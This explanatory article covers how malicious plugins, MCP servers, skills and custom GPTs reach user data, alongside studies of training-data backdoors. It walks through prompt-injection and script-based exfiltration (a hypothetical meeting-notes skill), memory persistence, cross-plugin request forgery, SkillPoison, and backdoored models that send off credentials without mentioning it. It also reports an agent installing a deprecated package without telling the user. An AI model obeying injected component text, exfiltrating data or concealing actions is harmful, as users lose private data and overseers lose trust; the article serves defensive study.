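# Malicious add-ons in AI assistants: how community-made workflows, plugins and skills reach user data

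## How an add-on's text and code reach a user's data

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude can read files, search mailboxes, run programs and send messages on a user's behalf. Much of this ability comes from add-ons, and almost anyone can write one. A component is any third-party add-on: a plugin, an MCP server, a skill, a workflow node or a browser extension. The host assistant is the application that loads the component and acts with the user's access, for example to documents or an email account.

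Component poisoning means placing harmful instructions or code in a component that a host assistant will load. Once the user installs the component, its text and code operate from inside the assistant. The attacker does not break into the user's computer or alter the model's weights, which are the numbers set during training.

### Where components run and whose access they use

How much user data a malicious component can reach depends largely on where its code runs. ChatGPT plugins, which OpenAI offered from 2023 to 2024, ran entirely on the publisher's server. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how each plugin came with a manifest listing its operations and the type of data each one took. The model filled in the values and ChatGPT sent the request. The publisher received whatever the model put into that request, but none of the publisher's code ran on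 the user's machine.

An MCP server is a program that offers tools to an assistant through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard from November 2024. Despite the name, these servers are usually programs that people install on their own computers, as Willison (2025) notes in *Model Context Protocol has prompt injection security problems*. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* guide warns that a local server runs with the same privileges as the application that starts it. Without a sandbox, which restricts the files, programs and network addresses that running code can reach, the server can open most of what the user can open. Other MCP servers run on the publisher's machines and typically use an OAuth token, a credential that lets software act on a user's account within stated limits.

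Workflow nodes belong to automation platforms such as n8n, where users chain steps together, for example to read a mailbox, pass the text to a model and write the result to a spreadsheet. A node's code runs on the machine that hosts the workflows. According to n8n's *Risks* page, nodes from the public npm registry have full access to that machine and to the data in the workflows that use them. n8n inspects some nodes and offers those separately as verified. The host machine can also have access that the user lacks. Compass Security's *The hidden privilege of automation platforms* (2026) describes an employee whose computer cannot reach a protected part of the company network, but who can build a workflow that logs in there because the connection comes from the platform.

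A skill is a folder that an AI assistant loads for certain tasks. It contains a file of natural-language instructions, SKILL.md, and sometimes scripts. Anthropic introduced the format in October 2025, and several dozen products now support it. A skill's scripts run wherever the host assistant does its work, which differs even among one company's products. According to Anthropic's *Agent Skills* documentation, skills on the Claude API run in a container without network access. On claude.ai, network access depends on user and administrator settings. In Claude Code, a programming assistant that runs on the user's computer, a skill has the same network access as any other program on that computer.

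Browser extensions can use the permissions a user grants them to read and change web pages, including pages where the user is already logged in.

### One context for everyone's text

A language model continues a single sequence of text, called its context, piece by piece. According to Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills*, the context starts with the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the name and description of every installed skill, and the user's message. When the model selects a skill as relevant, it loads the body of SKILL.md into the context, followed by any other files it needs from the skill's folder. Web pages and emails that a tool fetches also enter the context.

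Nothing inside the model enforces a boundary between these parts. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. A model predicts the next token, a word or fragment of a word, from all the text so far, and has no separate category for commands. Databases had a similar problem, called SQL injection, in which a visitor typed a command into a form field and the database ran it. Engineers fixed that by sending the query and the visitor's values through separate channels, but a model has only one channel. Developers can reduce the risk by training the model to give some text priority or by marking off quoted material. David C thinks it very possible that no one will ever eliminate the problem completely.

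Marking schemes, which only partly help elsewhere, help much less with skills. They protect trusted instructions from untrusted data, but Li and colleagues observe that a malicious SKILL.md already counts as trusted. The user installed it so that the model would follow it. MCP servers keep some separation because the model calls their tools with typed values. However, the tool descriptions, which the model reads to learn what a tool does and how to call it, are still free text, and the security firm Invariant Labs showed in 2025 that an attacker can hide instructions there.

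Prompt injection is the general name for text from someone other than the user or developer that the model follows as an instruction. Simon Willison, a programmer and writer, coined the term in 2022 by analogy with SQL injection. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, complains that many developers confuse it with jailbreaking, in which users themselves get a model to break its rules. Developers who therefore think of prompt injection as a way to embarrass the model's vendor tend to ignore it, although their own users lose data.

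### Instruction-level and code-level attacks

An add-on can do harm through its text alone. In an instruction-level attack, the text contains an instruction the user would not want followed, and the model carries it out with tools the host assistant already has. The instruction's position matters because a skill's description loads at startup, while its body loads only when a request matches. An instruction in the description can therefore affect the model once the skill is installed, even if no request ever matches it. Li and colleagues note that reviewers who study the body and skim the description are concentrating on the less consequential part.

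In a code-level attack, the harmful code is in a script or program, and the attacker only needs to trick the model into running it. When Claude runs a skill's script, only the output enters its context, not the code. In December 2025, researchers at Cato CTRL demonstrated the risk with a skill that offered to make GIF images. Its script downloaded and ran ransomware while returning ordinary-looking output to the assistant.

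An add-on can also split an attack between its text and its code so that neither looks malicious on its own. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Instructions to Exploits*, describe a skill for editing PowerPoint files whose instructions end with a mandatory backup step, which is a reasonable request. The script for that step uploads whatever file it receives to a fixed outside server, as many legitimate scripts do. A reviewer would have to read both to see that the skill sends every edited presentation off the user's machine.

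Computer security has older names for both routes. A confused deputy is a program that is tricked into using its legitimate access on behalf of someone who lacks that access. The term comes from Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, which describes an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold computing time. A compiler there had permission to write to its own directory so that it could store usage statistics, but the directory also held the company's billing file. When a user named the billing file as the destination for debugging output, the compiler overwrote the bills. It had permissions from both the user and the system, and no way to keep them separate.

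An assistant under an instruction-level attack is in much the same position, because its access comes from the user and its directions come from the component. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" because programmers can repair an ordinary deputy but, in his view, not a language model. He recommends safeguards outside the model that limit what it can do. He favours a simple rule, from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model handling text from some party should have no more privileges than that party.

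A malicious script running on the user's machine does not need to trick the assistant into misusing its authority, because it already has the authority of whoever ran it. Hardy mentions this problem, the Trojan horse, in passing as a companion to the confused deputy. Even a model that resisted every injected instruction would still be exposed if it ran a script whose contents it had not seen.

### The lethal trifecta

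Willison uses the name "lethal trifecta" for three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data through an assistant: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. Exfiltration (sending data to a party the user did not choose) is hard to prevent because a request to load an image from a web address can carry stolen text, and so can a link that the user clicks. Vendors have fixed most of the cases Willison collected by blocking the specific route the data took, but no vendor controls which tools a user combines from different publishers.

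The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) conclude that risk depends on the whole session. For example, whether a tool that searches email is safe depends on what else the assistant can do. A server can attach hints to its tools, such as a "read-only" flag, but a malicious server can flag a tool as read-only when it isn't. The maintainers therefore tell developers to rely on network controls or sandboxes where they need a guarantee.

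A malicious component can supply two of the trifecta's three parts. Its own text is the untrusted content, and a bundled script or remote server can send data out. The user then only has to provide the private data. The trifecta applies only to data theft. It doesn't cover attacks such as ransomware or an instruction to delete a mailbox, which do damage without sending anything to anyone.

### The threat model

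The attacker publishes a component and waits for someone to install it. In Li and colleagues' threat model for skills, the attacker can choose any publisher identity, change the component after people have installed it, control web pages and software packages that it fetches, and inflate its ratings. The attacker cannot change the model or its training data, break encryption, or force an installation, and has no access to the user's machine beyond what the component obtains. In *Taming OpenClaw*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) set similar limits on the attacker for OpenClaw, an open-source assistant with extensive access to its user's computer. They assume that the model's weights and the operating system are sound.

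The victim is the user, who expects the advertised function and often gets it. The attacker may want to steal files, messages, credentials such as passwords and access keys, or the history of conversations with the assistant. Another goal is to take actions the user hasn't authorised, such as making a payment, deleting a folder or sending a message in the user's name. The attacker may also want persistence, which means keeping influence after the session ends or after the user has removed the component.

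Different kinds of attacker can reach the user along this path, and a defence that stops one may not stop the others. A malicious publisher writes the component to do harm, so identity checks and review before listing may catch it. An attacker who hijacks an honest publisher's account gains that publisher's reputation and existing users, who receive the harmful version as a routine update. Identity checks do not help in this case because the account is genuine.

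An outsider can attack without an account, acting only through content the assistant takes in, such as a web page or a file. Deng and colleagues treat this attacker separately. The component itself may be harmless, in which case reviewing it finds nothing. Willison's standard example is an email addressed to the assistant, asking it to forward the password-reset messages in the inbox. The distinction between outsiders and publishers is less clear when a publisher keeps the component clean and puts the harmful text on a web page that the component reads.

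### A meeting-notes skill, step by step

Suppose someone publishes a skill called Clean Minutes that turns meeting transcripts into minutes and does it well. A required step near the end of SKILL.md is to archive the transcript folder with a bundled script. The script sends the folder's contents to the publisher.

The skill first appears on a registry, a public catalogue from which people install components. Users see its name, description and download count there. The publisher wrote the name and description, and can inflate the download count with automated accounts. The registry's operator could stop the skill at this point, but Li and colleagues report that the major skill marketplaces require no security review. Zhao and colleagues built a scanner that could automate such a review. It translates a skill's written instructions into simple program steps, joins them to the script's code,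 and traces where sensitive data can flow. On a test set of 117 malicious and 117 harmless skills, it caught 95.2 per cent of the malicious ones, averaged over five language models, and 80.2 per cent of its alarms were correct.

Most skills in a real registry are harmless. Zhao and colleagues confirmed just under one per cent of the skills they collected from one marketplace as malicious. At that rate, if the scanner flagged ordinary skills as often as it flagged the harmless ones in the test, a reviewer would face about 25 false alarms for every malicious skill found. The scanner can narrow the search, but people or further tests still have to check the skills it flags.

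Next, a project manager installs Clean Minutes in an assistant on her laptop. She sees the description and approves the skill once. Li and colleagues describe what follows with two sets of actions: *D*, those the skill declares (here, reading a transcript and writing minutes), and *A*, all those open to the assistant. The user believes she has approved *D*. But unless something else restricts the skill, it receives *A*, and the attacker can use the undeclared actions, *A* \ *D*.

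She could have read every file in the folder first, including the scripts, as Anthropic advises. Her employer could also scan it. Anthropic's *Get started with skill and plugin scanning* describes a check for Enterprise customers that inspects third-party skills and plugins at upload, then passes them, attaches a warning or blocks them. It is on by default for organisations that had not chosen a setting before 2 October 2026. It does not cover MCP servers or skills the organisation already had when scanning began.

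The skill begins to load when she asks for minutes of Tuesday's meeting. The model matches her request to the skill's description and reads the body of SKILL.md into its context, including the archive step. At most, she sees a notice that the assistant is using Clean Minutes. The host assistant could compare the file with the version she approved, which would expose a later change but not a step that was there from the start. The model might refuse to follow the instruction, but Li and colleagues note that models differ in how they respond to the same attack, so she cannot rely on a refusal.

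The assistant then writes good minutes and runs the archive script on the transcript folder, which also holds notes from a salary review. Depending on her settings, the assistant may first ask her to approve a script with a dull name, which she has little reason to refuse, or it may run the script without asking. Willison, in his *posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, notes that Anthropic has made auto mode, in which the software approves many actions without asking the user, the default in Claude Code on its Pro, Max and Team plans. If a sandbox exposed only Tuesday's transcript, the script could not read the salary notes.

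The skill sends the data as its last step, and the user sees only the finished minutes. The transfer fails in the Claude API's container, which has no network access, but succeeds in Claude Code without further restrictions. A host assistant could also block outgoing transfers once a session contains both private data and untrusted text, until the user approves the destination. Monitoring alone is weaker because the skill never had to declare what traffic is normal for it. In February 2026, the security company Mitiga demonstrated a test skill that copied out a whole software project in four user interactions and left the audit log empty.

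Clean Minutes may still affect the assistant after the user deletes it. Some assistants read a file of standing instructions at the start of every session, and a script with write access can add a line that the assistant would follow in later sessions. Li and colleagues consider this one of the easier problems to contain, because a host assistant can already detect unauthorised changes to such files or keep them read-only until the user confirms an edit.

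## How this differs from poisoning a model's training data

In training-data poisoning, the attacker places harmful examples in the data a model learns from, which changes the model's weights and affects everyone who uses it. Clean Minutes leaves the model unchanged, so if the user deletes the skill and everything it wrote to her laptop, the assistant behaves as it did before. Either attack can lead to a stolen password, but the attacker needs different things to carry out each one, and the repairs are different.

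### The 250-document study

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known measurement of training-data poisoning. The study, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, examined whether an attacker needs a fixed share of the training data or a fixed number of documents. Earlier work had assumed a fixed share, such as 0.1 per cent, which for a large model is an impractical amount of text.

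The team trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (weights) from scratch. Each model received about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the largest saw over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each model's text. They also trained the two smallest models on half and double that amount of text, and ran every combination three times, for 72 models in all.

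Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger, the word SUDO in angle brackets, and several hundred random tokens. The documents were meant to create a backdoor, a behaviour that stays hidden until a trigger appears. The model was supposed to write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

The researchers measured gibberish by its perplexity, a number that rises as text becomes less predictable. A rise of 50 already meant visibly worse text. With 250 documents, perplexity ended more than 200 above its normal level in models of every size, while 100 documents were too few. For the 13-billion-parameter model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training tokens.

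The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data in fine-tuning, the further training that adapts an existing model. The team trained Llama 3.1 8B to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack.

Making a model produce gibberish is very different from making it steal data, though. The team chose gibberish because they could measure it without any further training. They did not test whether the backdoor survives the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant. In a separate test, continued training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. Anthropic adds that attackers were already limited more by the difficulty of getting documents into a training set than by the number they could write. *Compositional Threat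 Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) concludes that the result makes poisoning more plausible but does not prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model to exfiltrate data.

### Later tests on more harmful behaviour

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a backdoor that acts on the user's computer. They trained models of up to 4 billion parameters on poisoned text, then used only clean data to turn them into agents that run commands. The poisoned documents taught the models to download and run an attacker's script when a trigger appeared. The more effective documents stated this rule in ordinary prose, which makes them hard to filter out.

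At a poisoning rate of 0.1 per cent, or about half a million documents, the backdoor remained after all the clean training. When the trigger was an ordinary file path containing the word "anthropic", the largest agent produced the harmful command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7 per cent of prompts. A rare string planted in the material the agent read worked on only 10.5 per cent. With 250 poisoned documents, the command did not appear in any of five runs. These were single runs on small models, but they are a good reason not to cite 250 as the number of documents needed for a data-stealing backdoor.

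Poisoning a model through fine-tuning takes fewer examples but more access. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) tested an attack in which a publisher releases a free model with a hidden backdoor. Once the system date reached 2026, the models did the requested work but also sent off the user's credentials on at least 99.6 per cent of requests. At the standard setting, their replies never mentioned sending them. Across 161 training runs, no model learned the backdoor from fewer than 750 poisoned examples, but adding clean data did not prevent models from learning it. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports that, in small models, diluting poisoned fine-tuning data can strengthen its effect.

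An outsider still has to get text into the training set. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the chance for comments posted on web pages. They simulated the comments on stored copies of pages and multiplied three probabilities:

- 3.4 per cent of pages had a comment section;
- 71.9 per cent of inserted comments survived conversion to plain text;
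- 5.5 per cent of the resulting documents passed the quality filters.

The product is about 0.13 per cent. At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to place 250 documents. That is feasible with automated posting, although the estimate treats every page with a comment section as open to the attacker.

Evidence is mixed on whether larger models are more vulnerable to poisoning. Hu and colleagues found that their backdoor grew stronger with model size. Graf and colleagues, who tried to make models favour one company over another, found that clean instruction training removed more of the effect in larger models. Both groups worked with models far smaller than today's leading ones.

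### The two attacks side by side

An attacker who uses a malicious add-on may need only a single file. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (2026) gives the example of a skill that summarises spreadsheets. Its last written step is to upload the spreadsheet to an outside address for "validation". The attack can work the first time an agent follows the instructions.

| | Training-data poisoning | Component poisoning |
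|---|---|---|
| Where the harmful content sits | In the model's weights | In the component's text or code |
| When it takes effect | After training and release, often only when a trigger appears | Once the host assistant loads the text or runs the code |
| Whom it affects | Anyone who uses the model or a version built on it | People who install the component, and others whose data their assistant can reach |
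| What the attacker must control | Documents that survive collection and filtering, or the fine-tuning data | One component that someone installs |
| Whether a reviewer can read it | The documents, if anyone finds them; the weights do not show it as text | Usually, except for code on the publisher's server |
| How to remove it | Replace the model, or retrain it without the poisoned data | Uninstall the component, then check settings and memory and replace exposed passwords and keys |
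| Whether retraining or changing the model helps | Yes, if the new model did not learn from the same data; extra clean training may fail | Only partly: another model may refuse the instructions, but a script does the same harm once it runs |

A readable file helps only if the reader recognises the problem. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) points out that malicious content can look like ordinary documentation. A publisher can also replace the content after the review. Removal is easier to organise than with a poisoned model, since a registry can delist a bad skill while the model stays in service.

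Some defences work against both attacks, because an agent steals data through a command or a tool call, whatever prompted it. Hu and colleagues recommend sandboxes, minimal privileges and human confirmation for risky operations. Pallakonda and colleagues built a monitor that checks each tool call before it runs. In a test, it caught every malicious call and wrongly flagged 1.73 per cent of legitimate ones. However, all the malicious calls contained the same command, so the test shows little about how the monitor would handle other attacks.

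### Instructions that outlast the component

Uninstalling a component is enough only if it left nothing behind. *MalSkillBench* (2026) describes a skill called project-init whose setup script adds a command to the agent's settings. The command downloads and runs the attacker's code in every new session, even if the user never uses the skill again.

An attacker can also get the agent to save the instruction itself. Many agents keep notes, called memory, that they consult in later sessions. *When Malicious Instructions Persist* (2026) tested an attack that hides instructions in otherwise harmless outside material and gets the agent to copy them into its memory. The injection succeeded in 73.7 per cent of cases on OpenClaw and 66.9 per cent on Claude Code. A warning in the agent's prompt substantially reduced how many instructions reached memory, but gave limited protection against those already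 stored.

The read-only protection that Li and colleagues suggest would suit a settings file, which rarely changes. It is awkward for a memory the agent is supposed to update as it works, because the user would have to approve each note and spot any bad ones.

Poisoned memory is closer to a malicious component than to poisoned training data because it is text stored outside the model. Someone can read and delete it, and retraining the model would not remove it. But the user has no component to uninstall and may not know that the poisoned memory exists.

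### SkillPoison: harmful skills from successful work

Some agents write their own skills. They keep records of completed tasks, pick out what worked and save it as guidance for later. *SkillPoison* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) showed that an attacker can corrupt this process with records of work that the agent did correctly.

The attacker in their experiment could choose up to 15 successful records and attach notes to them, but could not alter the work, its results or the finished skill. The method has three steps:

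1. Choose tasks in which some habit really did help.
2. Add notes that credit the habit for the success.
3. Combine records from different kinds of task, so that the habit looks like a general rule.

One such habit concerned pandas, a programming library for handling tables. Renumbering a table's rows and discarding their old labels was correct in the chosen tasks, but the agent turned this into general guidance. On a later problem, its program ran without an error but returned the wrong table, while an agent without the poisoned skill got the answer right.

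The researchers tested two systems that turn records into skills, AutoSkill and Trace2Skill, on three kinds of task. With Trace2Skill and the model DeepSeek V4-Flash, accuracy fell from 78.6 to 3.8 per cent on deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing, and from 53.6 to 36.0 per cent on pandas problems. With DeepSeek V4-Flash, between 18 and 96 per cent of previously correct answers turned wrong in the way the attacker intended, depending on the task and the system. With GPT-5.5, the range was 17 to 52 per cent.

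The records did little harm without the attacker's notes. On a test of logical inference with AutoSkill, the full attack cut accuracy from 94 to 24 per cent, but accuracy was 96 per cent when the notes were left out. Controlling who can add notes to an agent's records therefore looks like a promising defence. The experiment measured only wrong answers, so it does not show that the same method could make an agent leak data.

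In SkillPoison, as in training-data poisoning, the attacker chooses examples for a system to generalise from. But the result is a text file that a user can delete, and the model's weights stay the same. Deleting only the original records may not help. *SkillJack* (2026) tested a related attack, in which skills made from poisoned records triggered the harmful behaviour on 10 of 25 tasks. After the researchers deleted the records, the skills still triggered it on 8.

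### Abandoned MCP servers recalled from training data

Training data can also lead an agent to a risky component without any attacker. *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* (Zorz, 2026) describes research by the security company Glow, whose researchers read transcripts of real coding sessions in which an agent had installed or suggested a deprecated MCP server. In one session, the agent needed a server for GitHub, the code-hosting service. GitHub maintains its own, but the agent chose an older Anthropic example whose archived repository has a warning that it will receive no security updates.

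In 98 per cent of these sessions, the agent appeared to have supplied the name from its training data. In the rest, the user had asked for the old package. The researchers looked only at sessions involving a deprecated server, so the figure does not measure how often agents make this mistake.

They found four serious flaws in the old servers. The worst, in a server that controls a web browser, lets a prompt injection run any command on the user's machine. The maintainers do not plan to fix it, and nobody has yet seen an attacker exploit it. People and programs have downloaded the deprecated packages more than 17.3 million times since July 2025.

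Retraining would help here, which is unusual for a component problem, because a model with newer knowledge might recommend the maintained server. Nadav Claude Cohen, a researcher at Glow, thinks retraining is unlikely because of the cost. Host assistants could refuse deprecated packages instead. Asking the agent to check first is not enough, because in one session it looked up the package, found that it was deprecated, and installed it without telling the user.

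### What people mean by "data poisoning"

Researchers use "data poisoning" for attacks on more than one kind of data that assistants use. *SilentRetrieval* (2026) applies the term to documents planted in a collection that an assistant searches before it answers. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey, discusses a similar attack under the same heading as the 250-document study, in a section on attacks that compromise the model itself. But planted documents don't change the model's weights, and adding clean data affects this kind of attack differently. In *SilentRetrieval*, enlarging the collection from 100,000 to 21 million passages cut the attack's retrieval success from 86.4 to 74.2 per cent, because planted documents compete with genuine ones for each question.

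The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of software risks. Its 2025 list for applications built on language models has separate entries for prompt injection (ranked first), supply-chain risks (third), and data and model poisoning (fourth). The poisoning entry covers pretraining and fine-tuning data, as well as embeddings, the numerical form in which many search collections store text.

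A malicious skill fits two of these entries because it reaches the user through the supply chain and its written instructions then work as a prompt injection. A free model with a hidden backdoor also fits two, supply chain and poisoning. OWASP's separate list for agents, published in December 2025, has one entry for the agent supply chain and another for memory and context poisoning.

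## ChatGPT plugins and custom GPTs

ChatGPT plugins were the first large test of third-party components in a chat assistant. Launched by OpenAI in March 2023, they let ChatGPT search for flights, read web pages or work with a user's email. According to the security site Vulners, users could no longer install plugins or start new conversations with them from 19 March 2024. By then OpenAI had introduced custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that anyone could set up for a particular purpose and share. Custom GPTs could contact outside services through Actions, which worked much like plugins. OpenAI is now replacing custom GPTs with a newer product, also called plugins.

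### What the model read and what the publisher received

In 2023, a ChatGPT plugin consisted of two text files and a server. *LLM Platform Security* (Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner, 2023) uses the travel site Kayak's plugin as an example. The first file, the manifest, contained a link to a privacy policy and two descriptions of the plugin, one for the user and one for the model. The second file described in plain language what data each operation needed, such as a flight's departure point.

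When a user enabled a plugin, ChatGPT loaded the plugin's description and list of operations into the model's context. The model used the description to decide whether a request called for the plugin. The data ChatGPT then sent to the plugin's server could include details the user had not typed, such as their country and state. The server returned text, which the model used to write its answer.

A plugin's publisher received only the data the model sent, but also wrote the model's instructions for what to send. The publisher could request the user's whole question when a few keywords would do. The plugin's reply also went into the shared context, where any instruction in it could influence the model's next step. Because the code stayed on the publisher's server, the publisher could change it after OpenAI had reviewed the plugin.

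### Risks among live plugins

Iqbal and colleagues listed ways that users, plugins and the platform could attack one another. They started with attacks known from phones, browsers and smart-home devices, then revised the list after examining the 268 plugins in OpenAI's store on 6 June 2023 and a few later ones. They read the plugins' files and tested the suspicious plugins in ChatGPT.

The resulting framework groups attacks by who attacks whom, and then by the attacker's goal. These are some of the goals, with the number of plugins whose behaviour would have made each one possible:

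| Attacker's goal | Plugins | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Take over the user's machine | 2 | ChatSSHPlug asked for passwords or private keys to the user's servers |
| Take over the user's account on another service | 27 | A second developer listed an identical copy of the plugin Upskillr |
| Harvest user data | 35 | PDF Exporter received users' conversations in order to convert them |
| Take over the ChatGPT session | 6 | AMZPRO changed how ChatGPT answered unrelated requests |
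| Capture requests meant for another plugin | 12 | Lexi Shopper received Amazon requests from a user who had asked for no third-party service |
| Capture all requests on a topic | 14 | Expedia's description told ChatGPT to use it for every travel question |

The AMZPRO plugin helped people write product descriptions for Amazon, and its own description included an instruction for ChatGPT to always reply in English. After the researchers enabled the plugin, ChatGPT replied in English to a request in Urdu, even though it had not used the plugin. The instruction was harmless, but a malicious publisher could have put a harmful one in the same place.

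The researchers did not establish that any publisher meant harm, and some of the plugins may just have been carelessly designed. PDF Exporter needed the conversation to function. Its privacy policy said that it collected no personal information, but in the researchers' test the plugin received login details from the chat.

OpenAI replied that the reported issues posed no security risk to the platform. Iqbal and colleagues answered that users and plugins were at risk too. At least one plugin publisher had also reported a problem that only OpenAI could fix, and OpenAI had not fixed it. The researchers recommended that platforms run each plugin separately and control what passes between them, a recommendation that prompted later work on isolation.

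### One plugin setting off another

Security researcher Johann Rehberger showed in May 2023 that an attacker could steal data without publishing a plugin. He describes the test in *ChatGPT Plugin Exploit Explained*, on his blog Embrace the Red. The user had installed two legitimate plugins: WebPilot, which fetched web pages, and Zapier, which could read the user's Gmail.

Rehberger placed instructions on a web page. When ChatGPT fetched the page through WebPilot, the model followed them and used Zapier to find the latest email. It summarised the email, added the summary to a web address and used WebPilot to open that address, which sent the summary to the attacker's server. In *19th May 2023*, Willison (2023) called this the first working demonstration he had seen of prompt injection stealing private data through ChatGPT plugins.

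Rehberger named the attack cross-plugin request forgery, after an older web attack in which one site makes a visitor's browser send commands to another site. A reporter reproduced the first half of the attack for the Tom's Hardware article *ChatGPT Plugins Open Security Holes From PDFs, Websites and More*. He added a line about flights to a copy of a news article and asked ChatGPT for a summary. ChatGPT summarised the article correctly, then started a flight search without asking him.

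Zapier responded by requiring users to confirm such actions through an authenticated step. An ordinary confirmation link in the chat would not have been enough, because ChatGPT could have followed an injected instruction to open the link itself. The change protected Zapier's users, but any other plugin with access to a private account needed its own fix.

### Flaws in linking accounts

A plugin that worked with a private account needed the user's permission, usually through OAuth. In 2024, Salt Labs, the research arm of Salt Security, reported three flaws in this process.

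The first flaw was in ChatGPT, which did not check that the person who completed a plugin installation had also started it. An attacker could therefore trick someone into installing the attacker's plugin, and ChatGPT might then forward the victim's messages to that plugin.

The second flaw was in PluginLab, a framework that companies used to build plugins. PluginLab did not properly check who was asking for a login code, so an attacker could enter another user's ID and receive a code for that user. One affected plugin was AskTheCode, which answered questions about a user's code on GitHub. An attacker could use it to reach the victim's repositories, and SecurityWeek reported that the victim did not have to click on anything.

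The third flaw affected several plugins. Salt demonstrated it on Charts by Kesem AI, where an attacker could take over a user's plugin account by getting them to click a crafted link.

Salt had found the problems in June 2023. TechTarget reported that PluginLab and Kesem AI had fixed theirs and that the researchers saw no sign of anyone exploiting the problems. The PluginLab and Kesem AI flaws were ordinary mistakes in web login systems, so training the model to resist prompt injection would not have prevented them.

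### What custom GPTs collected

The builder of a custom GPT writes its instructions, uploads reference files if needed and chooses its tools. In *An In-Depth Investigation of Data Collection in LLM App Ecosystems*, Wu, Jaff and colleagues (2024) gathered 119,274 GPTs in May 2024 and found that only 4.6 per cent had Actions, which let them send data to outside services that the builder chose but often didn't run.

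The team used a language model to sort the Actions' descriptions of their inputs into 145 types of data. Half of the 4,592 Actions collected at least five items, and a fifth collected ten or more. Among the GPTs with Actions, 9.1 per cent had one that collected passwords, access keys or other credentials, although OpenAI prohibited this. Most of these GPTs asked for API keys, which let software use an online service, and only 0.7 per cent of the GPTs with Actions asked for passwords. Some needed the credentials to manage a service for the user, so collecting them was not necessarily theft. The 9.1 per cent figure also leaves out anything an Action collected without declaring it.

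Healthy Chef, a GPT that suggested recipes, sent the user's ingredients and dietary preferences to its recipe Action, but sent the entire request, including health details, to an advertising Action. Users could not see which Actions a GPT contained. Actions in the same GPT shared one context, so each could read the others' data and influence what they did. About nine per cent of the GPTs with Actions had more than one.

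Carrillo, Martin-Navarro and colleagues examined 44,102 inputs that 5,286 GPTs could send to outside services (*Personal Data Flows and Privacy Policy Traceability in Third-party LLM Apps*, 2026). They found that about 35 per cent of the inputs could carry sensitive or identifying information.

*GPTRACKER* (Shen, Shen and colleagues), the largest survey of GPTs that broke OpenAI's rules, collected 755,297 GPTs from the official store between March and October 2024. A language model scored each one's name, description and suggested opening prompts, and two people reviewed the 3,166 with high scores. They agreed on 2,051 violations, or 0.27 per cent of the total. The true number is probably higher, because the cut-off score missed about 17 per cent of the violations in a test sample and only a GPT's builder can see its full instructions.

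Most of these GPTs offered users forbidden help, such as disguising AI-written text, rather than attacking them. Shen and colleagues came closer to measuring the danger to users when they scanned the web addresses shown on all the GPTs. They found 50 malicious domains on 446 GPTs, most flagged for phishing or malware. One builder had made several GPTs to promote a phishing site posing as a trading platform. A GPT like that needs no Action, since the user only has to follow the link.

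### What the defences of the time left open

OpenAI reviewed plugins before listing them and said it would remove any that changed. But reviewers could not tell from the manifest what the publisher's server did with the data, and the store still listed two identical copies of Upskillr. For custom GPTs, OpenAI relied on automated checks, human reviewers and user reports. It acted quickly when Shen and colleagues sent it a detailed report of 1,804 violations on 11 September 2024, and 1,316 of those GPTs were gone two weeks later. Five builders put up replacements after a removal, one of whom just dropped the word "jailbroken" from the GPT's name.

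OpenAI told plugin publishers to ask users for confirmation before changing their data, so the safeguard depended on each publisher building it. It also didn't cover attacks that only read data. Embrace the Red's *OpenAI Removes the "Chat with Code" Plugin From Store* points out that an injected instruction could steal data this way because ChatGPT had several ways of sending out what a plugin returned. Removing Chat with Code, a powerful plugin that Rehberger had also exploited, still left the other plugins exposed.

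OpenAI also required a privacy-policy link for each Action, but *Tracking GPTs Third Party Service* (2025) found that the company did not review the policies' contents. Of the 109 outside domains in that study, 92 had an accessible policy, and one link was still a placeholder. *Do No Harm?* (2026) found accessible policies for only 73 of the 170 medical GPTs that had Actions.

Some working privacy policy links led to nothing useful. Wu and colleagues downloaded policies for 94 per cent of Actions and found many duplicates. Among the Actions whose policy appeared at least four times, 27 per cent had an empty policy and 3.8 per cent linked to a one-pixel image used to track visitors. An automated comparison found that only 5.8 per cent of Actions had a policy that matched the data they collected. The comparison was too strict, since about one in seven of the mismatches it flagged was a mistake.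 Carrillo and colleagues counted policies instead of Actions, and judged 15 per cent of the policies complete.

Even when a policy is accurate, users have only the publisher's word for it. OpenAI tells users in *GPTs in ChatGPT* that it does not audit or control how outside services use or store their data.

### ChatGPT's plugins in 2026

The replacement for custom GPTs grew out of apps, which connect ChatGPT to services such as Slack through MCP servers. OpenAI opened an app directory to outside developers in December 2025 and, according to Composio's *10 Best ChatGPT Plugins I'm Using in 2026* (2026), moved it into a new plugin directory on 9 July 2026. The standard retirement date for custom GPTs is 11 December 2026, although some workspaces have until February 2027.

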